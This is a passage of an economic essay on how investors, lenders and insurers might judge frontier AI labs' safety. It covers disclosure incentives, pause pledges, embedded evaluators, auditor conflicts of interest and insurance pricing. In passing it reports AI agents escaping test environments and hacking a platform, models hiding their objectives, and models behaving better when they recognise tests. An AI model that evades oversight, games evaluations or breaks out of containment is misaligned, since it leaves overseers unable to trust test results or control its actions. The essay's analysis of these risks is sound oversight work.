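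A delay can also cost a safe lab more than a careless one, depending on their positions in the race. Suppose the safe lab has the best model on the market and would lose $3 billion by delaying its next one, while the careless lab is behind, has few customers waiting and would lose only $1 billion. With the same $2 billion reward, only the careless lab would delay. Investors who take a delay as proof of safety would then pay extra for the careless lab. Once they noticed, they would treat a delay as a sign of a weak market position, and the safe lab could not use one to prove it is safe.

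### Why a lab can stay silent

A lab that can prove how safe it is doesn't need to send an expensive signal. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if sellers can prove their quality for free, nearly all should do so. Suppose five labs have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If all five keep quiet, investors assume each has the average score, 60. The labs with 80 and 100 then publish their scores to get better terms. Investors now assume that a silent lab has a score of 40, the average of the remaining three, so the lab with 60 publishes too. That lowers the assumed score to 30, and the lab with 40 publishes. Only the worst lab is still silent, so investors can infer that its score is 20.

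This argument depends on investors knowing that every lab has a score. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some labs never ran the tests, a lab with bad results can withhold them and look like a lab with no results.

The size of the hiding place is easy to work out in a simple case. Let scores be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let u be the chance that a lab has no results. A lab with results publishes them if its score is higher than the score investors assume for a silent lab. The two are equal at

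100 · √u / (1 + √u)

If a quarter of labs have no results, every lab that scores below 33 stays silent, because investors and insurers can't tell it apart from a lab with nothing to report. Even if only one lab in a hundred has no results, labs that score below 9 still stay silent.

Labs often don't know how safe their models are. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that models may notice when somebody is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the company expects its ability to measure their alignment (whether they act as intended) might decline. If that happens, any lab will be more believable when it gives the excuse that it has no reliable results.

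One lab's disclosure can make it harder to believe that other labs have nothing to report. After OpenAI said in July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, other labs searched their own systems. Anthropic found that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, and Google and Meta followed with similar reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. These labs may have had nothing to report before they looked. A lab that has disclosed nothing since then has either searched and found nothing, chosen not to search, or kept quiet, and investors cannot tell which. An insurer could ask the lab to confirm in writing that it carried out a particular search, and the lab would risk losing its cover if it lied.

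### What a credible signal needs

These models, and the steps by which a lab's conduct affects its financing costs, suggest five conditions a safety signal must meet to be useful to financiers.

1. Outsiders can observe it without relying on the lab's word.
2. It costs an unsafe lab more than a safe one, by enough that the unsafe lab would not copy it.
3. It predicts losses that the investor or insurer would bear. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damaged trust among business customers.
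4. The lab cannot easily withdraw it after getting the money.
5. Outsiders can compare it across labs.

Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, sorted costly signals into four types by when the sender incurs the cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies these types to governments and companies that work on AI.

| Type | When the sender pays | What a lab might do |
|---|---|---|
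| Tying hands | When it breaks a public promise | Promise to test every model before release |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens later | Build a large testing facility |
| Installment cost | Bit by bit in the future | Submit to continuing checks on how it uses its chips |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Design models whose reasoning people can follow |

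A careless lab may be able to afford a costly signal as easily as a careful one, so cost alone does not make a signal credible. A testing facility, for example, costs every lab about the same to build, so it distinguishes careful labs only if a careless lab would suffer more from what the tests found. Installment costs suit lenders better than upfront costs, since a lab has to keep paying them for as long as the loan lasts. CSET also warns that one sender's signals can contradict each other, and that openness can conflict with privacy and security.

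### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy, in which it committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other labs did. The same promise would have cost a careless lab more, because that lab would have had to pause more often.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally". Its reason is similar to the race described earlier. Anthropic argues that if a careful lab paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research.

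The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, which the February version defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must wait until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must match them before going ahead.

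Outsiders would struggle to enforce either commitment. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether the commitments apply and will have to use its judgement, so a bank that wrote them into a loan could not tell when the company had broken them.

Anthropic says its new goals for security and other safety work are "not hard commitments", although it will publicly grade its progress. It also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which investors can compare with the previous one.

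By 8 July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, not always to weaken it. One revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. But the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and at this rate a five-year loan would outlast many versions.

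Anthropic had already dropped a more specific promise. In 2023 it said that before training a model that needed its third level of safeguards, it would define the fourth level, including tests to warn that a model was approaching it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without those tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had restructured the levels in October 2024 and has a defined process for changing its policy. Revising a safety plan as the technology changes is reasonable, but investors still have to allow for such revisions, and Obsolete points out that the only penalty for breaking the policy is damage to the company's reputation.

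A lab will keep a promise only if breaking it would cost more than keeping it. If breaking a pledge to pause development would cost a lab $1 billion in lost trust, the lab will go through with a pause that costs $500 million but not one that costs $5 billion. The pledge is therefore least reliable for the longest and most expensive pauses, which the public may need most.

Eleven days after promising to take as long as safety required, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks. An actual delay is better evidence than a promise because the lab has begun to pay for it. But thezvi had judged in October that Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. If customers agreed, few would have left during the delay, so it would have cost Anthropic less than it would cost a lab with close rivals.

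Anthropic's dispute with the US military was probably more expensive. The company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue for a principle, but much weaker evidence of how well they prevent the accidents an insurer would pay for.

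### OpenAI's pause and the model it shelved

OpenAI's September pause was a response to a failure, so investors received bad news and good news together. Suppose careful labs have a 10% yearly chance of such an incident and careless ones 40%. After an incident, 90% of careful labs pause and 30% of careless ones do. An investor who began with even odds that a lab was careful should lower that to 20% after the incident, then raise it to 43% after the pause. The pause restores most of the investor's lost confidence in the lab, but not all of it.

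The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to interpret. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what kind of work it had done. Business customers want models that do both, so a lab that cared only about sales might have held the model back too. OpenAI had also released another model on 22 September, which gave it something new to sell in the meantime.

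Outsiders could see that the product did not come out during the pause, but they had only OpenAI's word that the training chips were idle.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026, citing safety. Postponing the listing delays OpenAI's access to public investors' money, but also spares it the disclosures that a prospectus requires. An investor could see the decision as restraint or as a way to avoid scrutiny.

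A lab risks even less by calling for the whole industry to slow down. After Amodei's essay of 12 September, the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in two days because traders feared that labs would buy fewer chips. It recovered partly because Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less, according to Hindustan Times. That reassurance made the call less informative because it reduced what the labs stood to lose. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and another model six days later. Rolfes thinks the labs' appeals for caution were meant to win over investors before the labs go public, and could also shut out smaller rivals by making the largest labs look like the safest investment.

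### System cards and computing power

In a system card, a lab describes a model's abilities, the tests it ran and the dangers it found. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, although it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous and gave access only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences first.

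The card gave outsiders far more to examine than a general promise would have. But writing a long card costs far less than training a model, and a careless lab can write one too. Each lab also chooses its own tests, so a lab that reports attackers got past its safeguards in 10% of attempts may simply have hired better attackers than a lab that reports 2%.

Withholding Mythos is a stronger signal than the card because it cost Anthropic sales. But it also publicized how powerful the model was, so investors who want to own the most advanced lab could have welcomed the news even if they had no interest in safety.

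Labs can put a number on their safety spending, but the figures are hard to compare because there is no agreed definition of safety work. Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week in July, a week the company chose itself. If it had also counted reliability research that used another 4%, the share would have risen to 10% with no change in the work being done.

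Devoting a higher share of chips to safety doesn't guarantee more safety research. A lab that devotes 6% of 1,000 chips to safety uses 60, while one that devotes 4% of 2,000 chips uses 80. A lab with a badly behaved model may also need a higher share because it has more to fix. The figure would be more useful if all labs reported a yearly average under one definition and an auditor checked it, though it would still measure effort instead of results.

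### Why a prospectus is different

A lab that misleads investors in a prospectus may have to compensate them. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstated or left out a fact that a reasonable investor would consider important. They do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay, unless they can show that they checked the statement carefully.

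This liability could be large. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares to the public at $83. If investors discovered that the company had hidden a serious safety failure, and the shares fell to $63, buyers could claim up to $19.6 billion. But the law measures the loss from the offering price. The shares closed at $126 on 4 December, so they could have fallen by a third without giving these buyers a loss to claim. Investors who bought later at higher prices would usually have to sue for fraud and prove that the company knowingly or recklessly deceived them.

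The threat of a lawsuit also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk factors are about 69,800 words long, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. The length could reflect greater danger, greater honesty or more cautious lawyers.

Specific facts are more useful to investors and insurers than general warnings. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Any lab could write this, however careful it is. A statement that a model had already bypassed its network restrictions is more useful because a court could find it true or false. American courts have also let investors sue companies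 that described a danger as merely possible when it had already happened.

Courts usually hold that no sensible investor would rely on vague optimism. They would probably put Anthropic's statement that "the market will reward" safe AI in that category, but not a false figure for safety spending. Investors would have more reason to believe a lab's safety spending figures if they appeared in the prospectus instead of a blog post.

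Under SB 53, California also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

The flotation also put some of the founders' own money at risk. The co-founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If an accident halved the share price in that time, each would lose at least $10 billion on paper. Their stakes give them a reason to prevent accidents, but banks ask for similar restrictions in most flotations, so a careless lab's founders would have signed the same terms.

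### The penalty for candour

A lab that looks hard for problems and reports them can seem more dangerous than one that doesn't. The LessWrong post *claude 4 you safety and alignment* argues that Anthropic's models have a reputation for alarming behaviour partly because Anthropic does more of the research that uncovers it and then publishes the results.

Suppose a careful lab has 100 incidents a year, finds 80% of them and reports 80. A careless lab has 200, finds 20% and reports 40. An insurer that charges by the number of reports would charge the careful lab twice as much, although it has half as many incidents.

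The same problem affects comparisons between real labs. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI in two months, and some became public through outside researchers and the Australian prime minister rather than OpenAI. A rival with three known incidents might be safer or have attracted less attention.

It is unclear how much candour costs a lab. Anthropic gave investors some of the most extreme warnings any company has given, and still sold its shares above the planned price range. This suggests that general warnings cost little, at least for a company whose revenue is growing quickly. A detailed account of a failure could cost more, because customers and their lawyers can use it against the lab.

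An insurer could reduce the penalty for finding and reporting more problems by measuring how well each lab finds them. Testers might secretly plant 50 faults in each lab's systems. If the careful lab finds 40 and the careless lab finds 10, the insurer can estimate that they catch 80% and 20% of real incidents. Dividing their 80 and 40 reported incidents by those rates gives estimated totals of 100 and 200, which correctly shows that the careless lab has more incidents. The estimate is reliable only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, and a model that hides its behaviour may be harder to catch than anything a tester could plant.

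## Who checks the labs, and can investors and insurers rely on them?

Only a lab can give outsiders the access they need to plant faults in its systems or confirm that its chips are idle during a pause. Until late 2026, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, that it had worked with the British and American government institutes and with private testers such as METR and Apollo Research. Outside testers received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final one.

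Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it doesn't lose a fee when it finds a problem. But it could lose access, because OpenAI let the institute's testers in voluntarily. Government testers concentrate on what a model can do, such as hacking. Their tests help an insurer judge how bad a loss might be, but not how likely the lab is to prevent it.

### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-level access, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The two companies have since agreed to very different terms.

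Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, according to its 15 October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions. OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

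| Evaluator | Lab | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, owned by Accenture | Anthropic | Models and their safeguards | Narrower access and publication rights than METR |
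| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview freely |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, and no publication about internal-only models |
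| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no evaluator can read staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

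Investors and insurers will see only part of what the evaluators learn. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, yet some of the break-ins of 2026 began in labs' internal tests. A public report could therefore leave out the models most likely to cause the next break-in. Transluce will give an uncensored version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and an insurer could ask to read it before offering cover.

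*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the blogger Mowshowitz, describes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and a lender then at least knows where to ask questions.

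As late as 5 October, both labs wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The labs feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal would stop an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but fewer people could then make the comparison between labs that investors and insurers need most.

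The evaluators also have little time for the material they must review. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had far worse judgement than people. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar complaint about METR's six-person team at Anthropic. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. METR's team can still find something serious, but an insurer shouldn't assume that anything it doesn't mention is safe.

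### Public scorecards

Each embedded evaluator examines one part of one lab. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares nine labs.

| Lab | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
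| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

Seven experts graded the labs for a safety index, using public information and the labs' survey answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a lab can improve its grade by publishing more without changing how it works. The index also covers the labs' promises, and its reviewers said the top four labs had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

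A lender might want to charge a C+ lab less than an F lab, but nobody has shown that labs with worse grades cause more damage. The four labs that disclosed break-ins between July and September also have the four highest grades, perhaps because labs that score well look harder for incidents and report more of them.

### When a lab chooses and pays its checker

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for Faculty's work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it could still lose a valuable partner over a harsh report.

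Suppose an evaluator has five labs as clients, and each pays it $10 million a year. If it fails a lab that deserves to fail, it loses that lab's $10 million. If it passes the lab and somebody exposes the mistake, it loses all five clients, worth $50 million a year. Passing the lab is therefore more profitable if the chance of exposure is below 20%. For an accounting firm with 1,000 equal clients, that threshold is only 0.1%. An evaluator of frontier labs will never have many clients, so it has less reason than the accounting firm to protect its reputation.

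Refusing payment removes part of this conflict. Transluce is accepting computing power, equipment and a workspace from OpenAI but no money, and METR does not charge labs for its evaluations. But both need the labs to invite them back. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Credit raters faced the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006.

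The agencies may also have made honest mistakes. GlobalCapital notes that mortgages had a safe record, and that new securities looked sound because raters relied on the past performance of their parts. A cleaner test of whether it matters who pays comes from the 1970s, when Moody's was already charging the companies that issued bonds but Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it began charging issuers in 1974, and then its ratings rose to match.

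### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the board to test a different system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before. The new rules made four changes.

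1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover the cost of honest measurements.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the engineers found that 59% did. Many auditors reported a figure just below the limit regardless of the plant's actual emissions. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and became more truthful only at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest people.

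The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the board reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

Labs could pay into a similar fund. If ten labs each contributed $10 million a year, they would raise $100 million annually, an amount Anthropic alone earned about every 13 hours in the third quarter. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

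The other parts of the experiment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign at random, while only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier lab. The experiment also made its changes all at once, so a central fund might achieve little without the repeated measurements. Those would be harder to repeat for AI, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney again, but two competent and honest teams may disagree about whether a model is safe. Finally, the auditors' reports went to a board that could close a plant, whereas an investor who reads a bad report about a lab can only offer less for its shares.

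### Should insurers hire the checkers?

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil proposes requiring labs to carry liability insurance and letting the insurers assess them or hire specialists to do it. Suppose an insurer covers a lab for up to $500 million, and a lenient evaluator puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 1% when it is really 2%. The insurer then undercharges by $5 million a year, so it has good reason to pay for a more accurate assessment and to dismiss an evaluator who is repeatedly wrong.

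Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of products. In 1893 insurers worried that the new electrical equipment at the Chicago World's Fair would cause a fire, and William Merrill, a young electrician, came to inspect the fair. The following year he founded the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau with the backing of fire insurers, who had no reason to want a lenient test because they lost money when buildings burned down.

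Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which looks like the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. Weil argues that the arrangement still works because a faulty toaster could injure the people who buy it, so they want the safety mark to be accurate. AI often endangers people who have no say in which model a company buys. Without pressure from customers, he thinks, someone else must stand to lose money if the evaluator is wrong.

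In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Joerg Proeve, a consultant who used to run operations at a cyber insurance firm, objects to evaluators also acting as insurers because their data is then no longer independent. AIUC, for example, certifies AI agents against its own standard and then sells insurance for them, with the insurer Beazley backing the policies. Unless AIUC shares in the losses, it gains from every sale whether or not its tests were right. An insurer that bears the losses has a reason to be accurate, but it may keep its findings from competitors or exaggerate a danger to sell more cover.

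Insurers sometimes prefer not to inspect their customers' systems. Proeve writes that an insurer may face a negligence suit if it scans a customer's network, finds a weakness and fails to act on it. Customers also hold back information that an insurer could use to refuse a claim. He therefore wants an independent body between the two, like a credit rating agency. But that again raises the question of who pays the agency. Insurers could fund it together, as they fund the highway safety institute, so that no single insurer controlled its ratings. For now they have little money for this. Proeve describes total premiums for dedicated AI cover as immaterial.

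Weil accepts that an insurer has little reason to study disasters far larger than its policy limit. He would make insurers publish their assessments and would hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of risks that the premium does not cover. He adds that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment during tests, also make a catastrophe less likely.

### From a test score to a price

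Even an honest evaluator can measure the wrong thing. To turn a test score into a premium, an insurer has to know how the score relates to the number of losses, how much each loss costs, and how many customers might have losses at the same time. Proeve has seen no public demonstration of all the steps from test score to premium.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to approve a million payments a year, and each wrong approval that staff miss costs $50,000. In tests, the agent wrongly approves two payments in every 10,000. In the first column, the agent does as well at work as in tests, and staff catch nearly all its mistakes. In the second, real payments are harder than those in the tests, and staff are less attentive.

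| | Work resembles the test | Work is harder than the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals per 10,000 | 2 | 6 |
| Share that staff catch | 95% | 80% |
| Losses per year | 10 | 120 |
| Expected claims per year | $500,000 | $6 million |

Insurance claims could differ by a factor of twelve for the same test score. Half as many mistakes on the test might warrant half the premium, but an insurer that doesn't know which column applies would struggle to justify the discount.

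Evaluators have made some progress on the first step. They can measure how often a model's output contains made-up facts and how often attacks on the model succeed, although Proeve notes that the results depend on the questions, the evaluator and the version of the model. Insurers know something about the cost of a loss when AI causes a familiar kind of harm, such as a data breach. But evidence is missing on whether better scores mean fewer losses. Proeve quotes Gallagher Re's finding that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose."

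Crash tests are an example of that evidence. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) compared ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety with deaths on the road. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. Both researchers worked for the institute, but they checked its ratings against thousands of real crashes.

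Nobody has a comparable record for AI labs, and the known incidents may be a small share of the total. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the allegation is right, most of those incidents were missing from the public lists available to insurers.

Weil replies that insurers have never waited for complete data. They covered satellite launches before they had any loss records, and they charge more when they are unsure of a risk. He expects this surcharge to act as a tax on secrecy, since a lab could lower it by making its risks easier to assess. This is plausible for risks that insurers know how to assess. But if they can't tell from published results which lab is safer, an open and careful lab pays the same surcharge as a careless one.

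### Models that recognise tests

Test results are also misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its prospectus. According to Wang and Soni, it adds that new abilities may go unnoticed until a released model has caused a serious incident.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of risky situations, but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators see misbehaviour in 1% of cases (5% × 0.2). If the next version recognises 96% of tests, they see 0.2%. An insurer that set its premium in proportion to this figure would cut the premium by four-fifths, even though the model had not become any safer.

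Car makers have exploited the same weakness. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. But researchers discovered the excess emissions by testing the cars on ordinary roads, and evaluators can likewise study how models behave in real use.

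The best argument for putting evaluators inside labs is that a model may behave well in a test because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo will check whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their developers during everyday internal work. Transluce will read the models' raw reasoning, where a model may mention that suspicion. Either method could fail, because a model might also behave well if it knows that people read its records.

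### When a score earns a discount

Once a score affects what a lab pays, the lab has a reason to improve the score in the cheapest way. Suppose a better score saves a lab $150 million a year. The lab could earn it by spending $100 million on the safeguards from the earlier example, or by spending $5 million to train its model on questions that resemble the test. A lab that considers only money would choose the second option, because it would gain $145 million instead of $50 million.

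The highway institute found something similar. In 2012 it introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass. In 2016 it ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for the same rating. The test had made drivers safer, but most of the manufacturers had done much less for passengers, whose side nobody had been testing. The institute added a passenger-side rating the following year.

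Evaluators can make this harder by keeping questions secret, changing them often and looking for problems that the lab did not expect. But an investor can't check a grade that comes from a secret test. Changing the questions also makes scores hard to compare from year to year, and insurers need several years of comparable scores to learn whether the scores predict losses.

### How long an assessment lasts

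The July safety index was missing important news by the end of that month, because OpenAI did not disclose its part in the Hugging Face attack until 21 July, two weeks after the index came out. An investor who consulted the grades before Anthropic's flotation in November would have relied on judgements at least four months old.

Detailed assessments can take almost as long as a model stays important. Apollo's team will spend four months inside OpenAI, and OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). If that took another month, a report on a new model would appear five months after its release. By then, the model might have only a month left in which to earn most of its money. The delay protects the public from anyone who would exploit the problems, but a lender would have priced the loan without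 knowing about them.

Weil proposes insuring the lab instead of each model, with a new assessment whenever the lab started a major training run, released a model for anyone to download, or its models developed abilities beyond those already tested. The existing policy would cover minor updates. Labs now release models so often that this approach would favour a permanent team of inspectors over an annual visit.

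Evaluators could also grade a lab's practices, such as how quickly it investigates warnings and who can stop a release. These change more slowly than models, so the grades would stay useful for longer, and an insurer could compare them across labs. But a lab with excellent practices can still train a dangerous model, so the insurer would have to choose between model test results that soon go out of date and grades that are less useful for predicting the next accident.

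## Can pricing pressure replace statute?

Insurers and investors still have no reliable way to grade labs. Lawmakers have the same problem, and they also have to agree with each other before they can act, so some people would rather rely on markets.

### The case for relying on markets

Supporters of market pressure often argue first that it works faster than legislation. In March 2026 David Sacks, then advising the White House, said Congress could pass an AI law within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the package, called the process "frustratingly slow". CSIS points out that Congress debated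 cybersecurity from the mid-1990s and passed only narrow laws. It says that insurers decided what companies did in practice, and that insurance was the only regulator that kept pace with the technology.

Supporters also expect insurers to build expertise, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that the job of regulating frontier AI "can be largely outsourced to the market". He adds that insurers will stop spending money on the danger if it turns out to be negligible. He thinks even crude pricing would help. A premium of 1% of revenue for every lab gives none of them a reason to test more carefully, but it grows with sales, so each lab has a little less reason to expand a risky product.

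Insurance can also work across borders. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured tankers, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to CSIS. This example supports the case for law as much as the case for markets, though, because governments ordered the cut-off and port rules made it effective.

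Market pressure works only if investors can lose their money. A lender who expected a bailout would have no reason to charge a careless lab more. David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, rejected the idea of a federal bailout in November 2025, writing that the country had at least five major frontier AI companies and "if one fails, others will take its place" (ProgramBusiness, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Rejects Idea Of Federal Bailout*, 2025).

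Some opponents of regulation do not explain who would price the risk instead. David Sacks said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favours market-led approaches to safety, and Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, has argued against more AI-specific rules, according to Business Today.

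### The case for putting law first

Insurers have so far used their speed mostly to prepare exclusions, which CSIS calls regulating "by withdrawal". CSIS also acknowledges that insurers are not accountable to voters and don't have to consider the public's interests except where these affect their own losses.

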